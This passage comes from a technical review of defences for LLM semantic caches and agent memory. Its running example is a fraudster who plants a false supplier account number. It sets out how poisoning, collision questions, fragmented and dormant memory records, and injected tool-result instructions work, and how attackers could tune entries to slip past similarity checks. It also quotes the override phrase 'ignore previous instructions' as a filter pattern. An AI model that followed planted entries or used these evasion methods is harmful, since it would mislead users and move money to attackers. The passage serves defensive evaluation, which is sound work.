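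It is also unclear why the stability score would identify false content. Two of its three parts depend on how similar an embedding is before and after the noise. The third also uses the embedding's closeness to the average of all memories. Two supplier records that differ only in the account number have almost the same embedding, so they should get almost the same score. The false record might gain protection through *c*, because each payment looks like a successful task until the real supplier complains. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method could try to write memories that remain stable under the noise.

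### Restoring an earlier state

If the company knows when the attack happened, it can restore the memory to its state just before. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory after every write. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo something, and the system looks for the matching snapshot. After the rollback, the agent is supposed to behave as if nothing after that snapshot had happened.

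A rollback removes the planted entry and everything in the memory derived from it, even if nobody recorded the links. It also removes every genuine entry stored later. If the fraudster's letter arrived 20 days ago and the assistant has since stored ten useful memories a day, a rollback discards 200 useful memories. ChronoMem keeps a log of all writes, so staff could restore the good ones, but they would again have to work out which entries came from the letter.

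*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a different system from MemTX, deals with updates that go wrong partway. One change to a memory can alter several database records, including the new version, the pointer that makes it current, and the event log. *MemTxn* saves the complete list of current versions before an update and restores all of it after a fault. This worked in all 272 test runs. Restoring only the record that the update was meant to change failed in all 136 runs with the two more complicated kinds of fault, leaving a mixture of old and new data.

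But something else has to detect the fault and trigger the recovery, and Cui and colleagues don't claim it works with simultaneous or repeated faults. MemTxn also checks that the words of a new value appear in the same order in the cited source. The fraudster's account number would pass this check, because the letter contains it.

Such tools are still rare. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and even fewer try to undo effects outside the memory. ChronoMem leaves that to the application. If the assistant has already paid the fraudster, restoring its memory won't bring the money back and may erase its record of the payment. The company should therefore keep a separate log of payments and the memories that supported each one, so that it can quickly find every transfer to the false account and ask the bank to recall it.

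## Re-checking borderline cases more strictly

Withdrawal and rollback begin only after someone has found a bad entry. A stricter check at the moment of use can stop an entry that nobody suspects yet, but running it on every request would undo much of the saving from reuse. Many designs therefore start with a fast check, usually a similarity score, that accepts clear matches and rejects clear mismatches, and they send only borderline cases to a slower test.

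Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, mostly set the upper limit to 0.97 and tried lower limits of 0.80 and above. With limits of 0.80 and 0.97, both refund questions from the earlier cosine example go to the strict test, since they score 0.96 and 0.936. The test should approve the stored answer for the $200 refund and reject it for refunds over $500. The supplier question scores 0.60, so it goes straight to the model.

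If a share *g* of requests falls in the grey zone, the average time for checking is

cheap check + *g* × strict check

If a fast check takes 10 milliseconds, a strict check takes 200, and 20% of requests fall in the grey zone and need both, the average checking time is 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 50 milliseconds. Requests in the grey zone take 210 milliseconds, or longer if the strict check rejects the match and the model has to answer. If wider limits put 60% of requests in the grey zone, the average checking time rises to 130 milliseconds.

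Wrong answers still get through when they fall above the upper limit, where nobody tests them, or in the grey zone, if the strict test approves them by mistake.

### A slower test isn't always a better one

Xin and Abouelseoud replayed about 210,000 chat prompts and web searches, and later 60,000 questions from Quora. For the stricter check, they used a cross-encoder, a small model that reads the new question and the cached answer together and scores how well they fit. The table shows the change in hit rate, in percentage points, compared with a plain similarity threshold that makes the same number of errors.

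| Strict test | Chat | Web search | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (simulated) | up to +20.6 | up to +27.9 | up to +11.3 |
| Ready-made cross-encoder | +0.9 to +3.1 | −1.7 to 0 | −0.5 to 0 |
| Same model, trained further on past grey-zone cases | up to +6.9 | up to +2.3 | up to +0.9 |

The ready-made cross-encoder made results worse on web searches because it was less accurate than the similarity score on borderline cases. Among the 5% of borderline cases that each method ranked highest, the similarity score was right 73.2% of the time and the cross-encoder 67.5%. Two larger ready-made models performed about the same as the cross-encoder. A check took about 33 milliseconds, and checking added 9 to 19 milliseconds per request on average, so time was not the obstacle.

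Further training needs examples labelled as right or wrong. It still helped when up to about 30% of the labels were wrong, but on web searches it needed about 1,000 examples to help at all. The training can also become badly out of date. In several years of customer messages to the telecom company Comcast, the share of grey-zone matches that were safe to reuse rose from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% afterwards. Training on the earlier messages lowered the model's chance of ranking a good match above a bad one from 86% to 68%. A simple statistical test on the labels detected the shift, but only about 60% of the way through the later period.

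Xin and Abouelseoud also tried raising the upper limit to 0.99. This sent more matches to the ready-made model, nearly all of them fine. The model rejected some of these, so the cache did worse than a plain threshold on both chat and search. If the aim is to catch ordinary mistakes, it seems best to accept the closest matches without re-checking them.

### Setting the limits from evidence

A single pair of limits applies to every entry, although some questions can be reworded far more than others without changing the answer. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives each entry its own rule. Whenever a request matches an entry but goes to the model anyway, the cache records the similarity and whether the stored answer agreed with the fresh one. It fits an S-shaped curve to these records to estimate *p*, the chance that the stored answer is right at a given similarity.

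The operator sets δ, the largest acceptable share of wrong answers. Requests that go to the model count as correct, so the cache has to send at least this share of them there:

(1 − δ − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

With δ at 2% and *p* at 95%, the share of requests the cache does not answer is 0.03 / 0.05 = 60%. The cache answers the other 40% and gets 5% of those wrong, so 2% of all requests get a wrong answer from the cache. If *p* is 98% or more, the cache can answer everything. Because *p* is only an estimate, vCache deliberately uses a pessimistic value.

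The guarantee holds only if requests are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change and the S-shaped curve fits. It also limits only how often cached answers disagree with the model, and the model can be wrong. When *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a vCache-style cache against known correct answers, 62% to 92% of the hits were wrong, because the model itself was wrong about that often. If the company's model still gives the old refund rule, vCache will count the old cached answer as correct.

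vCache is also slow to start. An entry can't serve anyone until it has at least four records of its own, and Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that 33% to 64% of decisions concerned entries with fewer. As a result, vCache used only 12% to 55% of the errors it was allowed. In Xin and Abouelseoud's tests its hit rate never passed 4%, whereas Cui, Ma and Tang measured 16% on chat prompts with a 1% error limit. One possible reason is that Xin and Abouelseoud's version stored every request as a new entry, which spread the records thinly, while vCache's published procedure adds an entry only when the existing answer was wrong.

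The slow start might help against poisoning. The first few questions that match a planted answer go to the model, whose replies should contradict it. The entry would then collect bad records before any user received the planted answer. This fails if the attacker also sends those first questions.

*Conformal calibration* makes no assumption about the shape of a curve. The operator scores a set of examples with known outcomes and sets the limit so that only a chosen share of them would have gone wrong. The same share then holds for new cases, provided they resemble the examples. Cui, Ma and Tang set a limit this way using the first 10% of a stream in which the subjects arrived one after another. By the end, the rate of wrong answers had reached 11.4% to 12.5%, against a permitted 1%.

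Their own system, Surplus, keeps measuring. It sorts requests into groups by estimated risk, answers the safest groups from the cache, and opens riskier ones only while the estimated total of errors stays within the limit. It also picks a random share φ of would-be hits and sends them to the model, to see whether the cached answer would have been wrong. The estimated number of wrong answers served is

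wrong answers found in the audit × (1 − φ) / φ

If the system audits 5% of hits and finds four wrong answers, it has probably served about 76 wrong answers. This estimate stays right on average when the requests change, because the system chooses which hits to audit at random. Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations of request stream and limit, compared with 14 for vCache. On the three shuffled streams, it served 40% more hits than vCache.

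### Checking after the reply has gone out

An operator can avoid the delay by running the strict test in the background. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Krites, an Apple design for a two-part cache. One part holds answers that staff or a stronger model have vetted in advance, and the other fills with ordinary replies. When a question falls just short of matching a vetted answer, the user gets whatever the normal rules provide. Afterwards, a language model judges whether the vetted answer would have suited the question. If so, Krites copies that answer into the ordinary part under the question's wording.

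In simulations, this raised the number of requests that got a vetted answer by 136% on chat prompts and 290% on web searches, with no added delay. The simulated judge never made a mistake. A real judge, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 borderline pairs.

Background checking does little for security. The user whose question prompted the check already has a reply, and Krites only approves additional matches, so a planted answer that clears the normal threshold still reaches users. The copies are also derived entries, so if finance replaces the vetted answer about refunds, someone has to withdraw every copy too or wait for them to expire.

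### Comparing the opening of a fresh answer

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the cached answer before the user sees it. An attacker can word a question so that it collides with someone else's, but has much less control over what the model would tell that other person. When LaCache finds a match, it generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, embeds them, and compares them with the first 20 tokens of the cached one. It serves the cached answer only if the similarity score is high enough (at least 0.70 in the main set-up).

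Without the check, answers planted by four kinds of attack reached the targeted question in 80% to 97% of cases. With LaCache, the rates were 0%, 1%, 4% and 14%. But legitimate rewordings then got the cached answer 93% of the time instead of always. With a different embedding model, they got it 85% or 86% of the time.

Each check takes 109 milliseconds if the main model writes the opening, 69 if a component built into it drafts the tokens first, and 50 if a separate small model drafts them. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache keeps 73% to 97% of the computation a semantic cache saves, and that it keeps the most when answers are long and hits are frequent. But these estimates assume that LaCache approves every match. It approved 92.8% of legitimate rewordings, and at that rate the same cost formula gives about 66% to 89%.

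Liang and colleagues prove that LaCache catches an attack with high probability if the planted answer differs substantially in meaning from the real one and the difference shows in the opening. Many harmful answers don't meet the first condition. In the paper's example, a cached answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital has a similarity of 0.82 to the genuine opening. An answer that water boils at 80 degrees scores 0.83. Correct answers score higher, but LaCache would still serve these two because they score above 0.70. A false account number in an otherwise normal sentence would very likely pass as well.

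The second condition fails when an answer begins correctly and goes wrong later. The strongest version of this attack succeeded in 34 of 200 attempts (17%). Liang and colleagues read all 34 answers and found that 29 gave the complete genuine answer before the malicious part, which often contradicted it. Such a contradiction would make many users suspicious. But a false addition doesn't have to contradict the genuine answer. For example, a correct explanation of the refund rule could end with a false note that a supplier has changed banks.

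*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares LaCache with other checks, each set to reject about 5% of legitimate hits. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish.

| Check | False answer worked into a fluent question | False answer added to a genuine question | Question optimised to collide | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 80.2% | 91.6% | None |
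| LaCache | 5.6% | 44.9% | 0% | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 6.4% | 23.6% | 0% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion check | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.02 ms |

LaCache blocked 39%, 37% and 100% of the planted entries in the three groups, but many of those it let through in the first group did no harm.

The team devised the deletion check themselves. An attacker's question usually combines a rewording of the target question with extra text that produces the false answer. Deleting the extra text should therefore make the stored question more similar to the user's, whereas deleting part of an honest rewording usually makes it less similar. If some deletion raises the similarity, the check tests whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer, so that a harmless "please answer briefly" doesn't count against an entry. The cache computes the embeddings of the shortened questions when it stores the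 entry, so the check takes almost no time later.

The re-check finds only answers that extra text produced. The old refund answer would pass because it came from an ordinary question, and the team assumes that the model answers any plain rewording correctly.

### Whether attacks fall in the grey zone

A two-stage check protects against attackers only if their entries fall within the similarity range that gets the strict test. Liang and colleagues examined this by applying LaCache's comparison to only part of the similarity range and serving all closer matches without it. The cache's own threshold was 0.80.

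| Similarity range checked | Collision attack still served | Injected answer still served | Legitimate hits served |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.80 to 0.82 | 65.3% | 71.9% | 100% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 30.7% | 2.2% | 99.4% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 98.2% |
| All hits | 0.4% | 0.6% | 92.8% |

They conclude that LaCache should check every hit, because a range wide enough to be safe contains nearly all the attacks anyway. That reason is weak by itself, because a good grey zone should contain the attacks, and its downside depends on how many legitimate hits it also contains. On these figures, checking only hits up to 0.90 looks better than checking everything, since it serves 5.4 percentage points more of the legitimate hits and stops almost as many attacks.

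A stronger reason is that the program that optimised the attack questions stopped as soon as their similarity reached 0.85, which helps explain why few of them scored above 0.90. An attacker who knew that the cache checks only up to 0.90 might aim higher. Liang and colleagues did not test this inference, but it fits the GPTCache experiments described earlier, in which poisoning worked about equally well until the threshold passed 0.95.

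So the best upper limit depends on who can write to the cache. If only finance staff can, the main danger is an accidental mismatch, and Xin and Abouelseoud's results support not re-checking the closest matches. No similarity score is safe in a cache that any user can fill, because an attacker can influence the score.

Randomly checking hits above the upper limit would be a compromise. If the system checks 10% of those hits and deletes any entry that fails, a planted answer that would otherwise be served ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being checked at least once. Ten users might still see it before the system checks it, and the check works only if the strict test can detect that the answer is bad.

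### Re-checking long-term memories

The score that decides what to escalate need not be similarity. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look at who wrote the records and when. For each question, their system takes the four memories that the agent retrieved and passes them through up to three tiers:

1. Software measures how many were written close together in time, by the same writer and in the same context, such as one session. If the combined score is too high, it flags the set without calling a model.
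2. Otherwise, a language model rates how likely each record is to be malicious. If the highest rating exceeds a limit set by conformal calibration, the system flags the set.
3. It accepts the rest.

In one example, a single writer stored three of the four records within four seconds in the same session. The combined score was 0.91, above the limit of 0.78, so the software flagged the set.

Across 48 combinations of model, search method and question set, the language model alone caught 38% of poisoned sets on average. On Mistral-7B it caught none, because it also rated harmless records as almost certainly malicious, and calibration then set the threshold too high for any score to exceed. The metadata score alone caught 99%, as did the full system, so the language model added almost nothing to detection in these tests.

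MemShield made 67.8% fewer model calls than checking every record, but that reduction depends on the mix of test cases. Each combination had 60 poisoned sets of memories and 30 clean ones, and the metadata score flagged nearly all the poisoned sets without a model call. The score never clears a set, so every set it doesn't flag goes to the model. In a company that is rarely attacked, the model would check almost every set, and the reduction would nearly disappear.

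The conference abstract by Deshmukh and Das puts false alarms within a calculated bound of about 8.2%, but the detailed results give an average of 9.6%. The bound comes from calibrating the language model's ratings on 30 clean examples, and the metadata score adds further false alarms. An employee who enters several suppliers' details in one morning could easily trigger one.

An attacker who varied the writers, times and contexts together cut detection to 47%. MemShield also needs at least two planted records among the four, so it isn't designed to catch a single one, such as the fraudster's letter.

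*A-MemGuard* (2026) has the agent work out a line of reasoning from each of several related memories, then flags any memory whose reasoning conflicts with the others. It also turns each failure it detects into a lesson, kept in a separate store, that the agent consults before later actions. This is meant to stop a successful attack from becoming a precedent for the next one. In the paper's tests, attack success fell by more than 95% with little loss of usefulness.

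Comparing memories only helps if there are reliable ones to compare against. If several memories already contain the supplier's genuine account, the false one should stand out, but a new supplier may have no other record. The method might also flag the new refund rule because older memories contradict it, just as six old manuals can outweigh one new memo.

### Fragments that are harmful only together

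All the memory attacks so far use records that are individually false or suspicious, or that repeat each other. *MemPoison* also includes attacks that split a false claim across several records. For example, three notes, saved weeks apart, might state that a supplier has two bank accounts, that it prefers the newer one for large invoices, and that the newer one has a certain number. Each note is plausible on its own, and the assistant pays the fraudster only when it retrieves all three and combines them.

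The researchers ran the benchmark's 1,227 cases on ten models. The table shows how often the planted records led to the attacker's intended response. A *dormant* record is a single record that has no effect until a certain situation comes up, such as preparing a monthly report.

| Defence | One openly false record | Fragments | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check on each new record | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
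| Language model judges each new record | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Ranking, consistency check and anomaly filter together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped about nine-tenths of the attacks that used one false record, but little more than half of those that used fragments. A stricter judge would not fully solve this, because the system stores each fragment before the evidence against it is available. A cascade that scores records individually has the same weakness, since each fragment can look safe enough to skip the strict test.

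But a fragment attack can fail in more ways. When the researchers removed the planted fragments from what the agent had retrieved, 88.9% of the corrupted responses became correct again. The agent often needs every fragment, so losing one is enough to stop the attack. This probably explains why ranking by source reliability, which barely affected single false records, cut the success of fragment attacks by two-thirds. Under the defences that screen new records, 38.6% of the fragment attacks got into memory but failed because the agent never retrieved the whole set.

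A re-check for claims split across several records has to examine the retrieved records together, along with the action they are about to support. Ten records form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so testing every combination separately would take many model calls. Showing a model all ten records and the proposed payment takes only one call, although the model may still accept the false claim. Origin labels and a lookup in the supplier registry are more reliable here, since neither depends on how the attacker divides up the claim.

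## What the controls cost in ordinary use, alone and together

Most requests involve neither an attacker nor an outdated entry, but the assistant pays for its controls on all of them. Five costs matter:

- *Extra computation*: the tokens the controls use, as a share of what the assistant uses without them.
- *Delay*: the added wait, on average and for the slowest requests.
- *Lost cache hits*: requests that the cache could have answered but that now go to the model.
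- *False quarantine*: the share of legitimate entries withheld, and the share of requests that lose at least one.
- *Repetition*: how often users have to restate something the system forgot or withheld.

An accuracy score can miss all of these. If the assistant withholds an employee's preference and she types it again, the final answer is correct and counts as a success.

### Four memory defences with nobody attacking

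Bhowmik measured extra computation, false quarantine and accuracy on LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations with questions about them. The study used the first 150 turns of five conversations and 255 questions, 55 of them about things the conversation didn't support. It tested four defences:

- *Sanitisation* blocks a turn that matches any of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions".
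- *Provenance checking* blocks turns that didn't come from the user.
- *Anomaly detection* has a model judge each turn before the system extracts memories from it.
- A *read-time filter* has a model judge each of the ten memories retrieved for a question, without seeing the question or the turn the memory came from.

The six set-ups were no defence, each of the four defences alone, and all four together. Each set-up ran three times on each conversation, for a total of 90 runs. Accuracy in the table covers the 200 answerable questions.

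| Defence | Extra tokens | Legitimate items blocked | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0% | None of 2,250 turns | +0.7 (includes zero) |
| Provenance checking | 0% | None of 2,250 turns | +0.8 (includes zero) |
| Anomaly detection | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) |
| Read-time filter | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) |
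| All four | 4.5% | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) |

No defence detectably lowered accuracy. The 4.7-point gain probably isn't a real benefit, because blocking one turn changes which memories the system extracts from later turns, and accuracy can differ a lot by chance. In one conversation, it rose by 9 points under provenance checking, even though the check had blocked nothing.

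The read-time filter rejected only 2.2% of the memories it checked, but each question drew on ten, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An annotator who didn't know how the answers had turned out reviewed 50 of these removals, and Bhowmik decided four unclear cases. They found 48 of the 50 unjustified. Of those 48, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, but the answer changed from right to wrong in only three of those 26 cases. Bhowmik suggests showing the filter the question and the original turn, but this would use more tokens, and the study did not test it.

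### What the zeros mean

Provenance checking could not have blocked anything, because LoCoMo doesn't record where turns came from and the software treated them all as the user's. At the company in the earlier examples, the same rule would block every supplier's letter, including genuine ones. Sanitisation could have blocked turns containing phrases like "system prompt", but friends chatting rarely use such phrases, whereas a security team might use them every day.

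A result of "no detectable loss" does not rule out a real one. The intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points either side of the estimates. For the read-time filter, the data are compatible with a loss of 2.6 points, which would mean 260 more wrong answers a day at 10,000 questions a day. With only five conversations, a test that counts each one as a single observation can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, so it would miss the usual 0.05 threshold even if all five got worse.

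The token figures depend on how people use the assistant. Bhowmik's system processed 750 turns for every 255 questions, and extracting memories from those turns used many of the tokens in the baseline. The filter's share of tokens would be higher in an assistant that answers questions far more often than it stores memories. The study didn't measure delay. The filter makes ten extra model calls per question, which would add five seconds if each call took half a second and they ran one after another.

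An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point drop in accuracy to the read-time filter, but about two-thirds of that drop came from a change of model. The defended assistant used GPT-4o mini for both the filter and the final answers, while the undefended assistant answered with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When Bhowmik ran GPT-4o mini with no defence, accuracy was 2.9 points lower than with Gemini. Adding the filter lowered it by another 1.5 points, which was within the margin of error.

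### Detectors that stop ordinary work

Other tests have found much larger losses. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a ProtectAI detector that stopped the agent whenever a tool result looked like an injected instruction. With no attacker present, the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed fell from 69.0% to 41.5%. But some defences helped, such as repeating the user's request after each tool call, which raised completion to 85.5%.

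That result is from 2024, but the problem persists with newer models. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that ProtectAI's detector and a later one, PIGuard, cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model they tested. DRIFT, which restricts an agent's tool calls to a plan based on the user's request, lowered task completion on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%.

The choice of detector matters a lot. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 tasks and ran 15 detectors on the harmless results. The table shows four of them. Detection rates are for the benchmark's fixed attacks, with each detector set to flag 1% of harmless results.

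| Detector | Harmless tasks stopped at the default setting | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% |

PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence. Liu also found that ProtectAI v2 flagged about 1% of emails but 30% of AgentDojo's tool results. This gap may explain much of the difference from Bhowmik's findings, since LoCoMo contains only conversation. A company whose assistant stores tool results should test its defences on them.

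False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a detector flags a share *p* of harmless results, a task with *n* such results has a roughly 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of at least one false alarm. AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 results, so a 30% false alarm rate should stop about 71% of tasks, close to what Liu measured. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports a median of 42 model calls per session in public records of coding agents. With one tool result per call, even a 1% false alarm rate would interrupt about a third of such sessions.

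### Isolation makes short time limits more expensive

In the earlier refund example, separate namespaces lowered the hit rate under a one-hour limit. The table uses the same rates of questions and changes, and adds a ten-minute limit and the limit needed to restore a 91% hit rate.

| Namespaces | Hit rate, 1-hour limit | Hit rate, 10-minute limit | Limit needed for a 91% hit rate | Stale share of hits at that limit |
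|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 91% | 62.5% | 1 hour | 5% |
| One per department (10) | 50% | 14% | 10 hours | 37% |
| One per employee (100) | 9% | 2% | 100 hours | 90% |

Without invalidation, a company with ten departments can therefore have few hits or many stale ones. Suppose instead that nine out of ten changes to the rule immediately remove the old answer from every department's cache. With a ten-hour limit, the hit rate would then be about 87%, and about 4% of hits would be stale. The time limit is needed only for the changes that invalidation misses.

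Isolation also raises costs because users in separate namespaces can't share cached prefixes. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports how such sharing affected costs in tests of coding agents. Adding retrieved code to the prompt seemed to raise costs by only 8%, but several versions of the experiment were running side by side, and some reused prefixes that others had just processed. The increase was 36% when the researchers counted only what each run could have reused from its own earlier requests.

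### Frequent edits undo prefix-cache savings

Removing an outdated entry from the middle of a prompt shortens later requests, but the system has to recompute everything after it once. Yang and colleagues give a rule for when this saves money. Let *B* be the tokens removed, *S* the tokens after them and *c* the price of cached input as a fraction of the ordinary price. Removal pays if the number of remaining requests is more than

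(1 − *c*) · *S* / (*c* · *B*)

If *B* is 1,000, *S* is 5,000 and cached input costs a tenth of the ordinary price, the session needs more than 45 further requests. If cached input costs half the ordinary price, it needs more than five. The rule assumes the agent behaves the same way after the edit.

In tests, a common policy that hides all but the latest ten tool results raised costs by 116% on one model and 87% on another when cached input was a tenth of the normal price. With no cache discount, it cut costs by 19% and 25%. Hiding old results in batches, and only when the rule predicted a saving, kept costs within 3% of the cost of leaving everything in. On one model, the original policy also led the agent to fetch hidden text again about twice per run.

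The potential loss is large because agents reread so much. Yang and colleagues cite records of 8,058 sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, in which 95.6% of input came from the cache. With cached input at a tenth of the ordinary price, the total input bill is about 14% of what it would be without caching. If the software changed something at the very start of the prompt before each request, the bill would be about seven times as high. Losing the cache also adds delay. A small model took about three seconds to process 36,000 uncached tokens on the hardware tested in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*.

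*Callo* (2026) argues that this cost is why agents only add to their context by default, even though removing redundant material could cut input by 40% to 60% without reducing the number of tasks solved. This habit also weakens security, because outdated and planted text stays in the prompt. An operator who finds a planted instruction should remove it whatever it costs.

The cost of a routine update depends partly on where it changes the prompt. *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) found that most of a prompt stayed cached when its system text changed with every request, because the long list of tool descriptions was cached separately. In *TokenPilot* (2026), replacing parts of the prompt that change with stable placeholders cut the cost of a set of tasks from $8.31 to $4.35, and removing unneeded context lowered it to $2.87.

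Refreshing context less often saves money too. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), refreshing an agent's selected context every 5 steps cost $0.66, while refreshing it every 20 steps cost $0.55. The agent completed every task at every interval, so the test was too easy to show whether longer intervals do any harm.

### Checks that break one another

In Bhowmik's study, the combined overhead of the four defences was the sum of their individual overheads. That may be because the defences rarely blocked anything and never rewrote text. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 combinations of one to four defences against injected instructions, and several of those defences do rewrite text. The table shows three of the combinations on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

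| Defences | Tasks completed without an attacker | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Average time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.3% | 15 s | 1× |
| Mark outside text, limit the available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 23 s | 0.6× |
| Check tool calls, clean tool results | 50% | 0% | 935 s | 3.0× |
| Mark outside text, clean results twice, check tool calls | 5% | 0% | 11 s | 3.1× |

The last combination was fast, probably because most runs failed early. Chen and colleagues examined its 38 failed tasks and attributed 30 to interactions between the defences. In related tests, one defence added a marker to each word of outside text, so file number 3 appeared in that text under a name that no file had. The markers also made the title "Help me" long enough for a cleaning tool to inspect. The tool removed "Help" as a suspected instruction, and the agent wrote only "me" into the file.

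Keeping a record of where each piece of cleaned text belonged raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and the fixed attacks still failed. But attacks designed for the larger combination succeeded 8% of the time, the same rate as for the pair that marked text and limited tools. Each completion rate comes from only 40 tasks, and the researchers chose this combination for closer study because it did so badly, so it isn't typical.

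Bhowmik ran into a simpler conflict. Each defence wrapped the next, so the read-time filter couldn't reach the memory store and crashed on every question until Bhowmik fixed it. The crashes were easy to notice, but the earlier version of the software had treated a failed check as approval, so a broken defence could have looked like one that never found anything wrong.

Operators may want to cache the verdicts of slow checks, but a cached verdict can also go stale. Chen and colleagues recommend reusing one only if the text, the policy and the state of the task are all unchanged.

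### One design for three entries

Suppose the company's assistant stores a price list that changes every morning at eight, an employee's preference for vegetarian food, and the rule that every refund needs approval. A reasonable design would treat them differently:

| | Daily price list | Dietary preference | Refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | At eight the next morning, however often staff read it | None, but the assistant asks about it once a year | Valid for one refund after a check against finance's current policy |
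| Scope | Sales staff can read it; only the pricing system can change it | That employee only, for meals and travel | Staff who handle refunds can read it; only finance can change it |
| Invalidation | A correction withdraws the old list, cached answers and unsent quotes | Her new statement replaces it; a request to forget it deletes it and any copies | Finance's new rule marks the old one invalid and flags plans based on it |
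| Re-check | Compare the list's version number before sending a quote | Show the preference in the booking before she confirms | Check the policy and the approval before every refund |
| If the check fails | Hold the quote | Ask her | Stop and ask a person |

The price list changes at a known time, so a fixed expiry time suits it. The list belongs near the end of the prompt. Answers about prices should require an exact product code, because products with nearly identical names can have very different prices.

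Losing the dietary preference is mainly an annoyance, but frequent expiry would make users repeat it more often than the avoided errors would justify. A narrow scope makes sense because food choices can reveal a person's health or religion. An allergy would need a stricter check, since a mistake could be dangerous.

A slow check is acceptable for the refund rule because refunds are rare. If 40 of the assistant's 2,000 daily requests are refunds, a four-second check on each one adds an average of 0.08 seconds per request.

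A single policy for all three entries would work badly. With a 24-hour limit, the employee would have to restate her diet every day, while the assistant could follow an old refund rule for up to a day after finance changed it.

### Which control addresses which failure

In this table, a misdirected entry is a correct one that reaches someone who shouldn't see it.

| Control | Stale entry | Poisoned entry | Misdirected entry | Main cost |
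|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Limits how long it stays in use | Limits exposure, unless the attacker can plant it again | Doesn't prevent it | Lost hits, repetition |
| Isolation | No effect | Limits how many people it reaches | Prevents it if the boundary separates the right people | Lost hits |
| Limits on memory access | Little effect if the source is trusted | Can stop it from authorising actions, but it may still bias answers | Prevents it if scopes match access rights | Extra approvals, repetition |
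| Fresh run | Corrects it if the source is current | Avoids it if the source is independent | Prevents it for anything the run leaves out | Computation, delay, repetition |
| Invalidation | Removes it once someone or something notices the change | Removes it once someone finds it | Stops further exposure only | False quarantine |
| Withdrawal of derived entries | Removes recorded summaries and plans | Removes recorded summaries and plans | Removes recorded copies | Record-keeping, rebuilding |
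| Re-checking | Catches it if the check consults a current source | Catches some, depending on the check | Catches it only if the check covers the reader's access rights | Delay, false quarantine |
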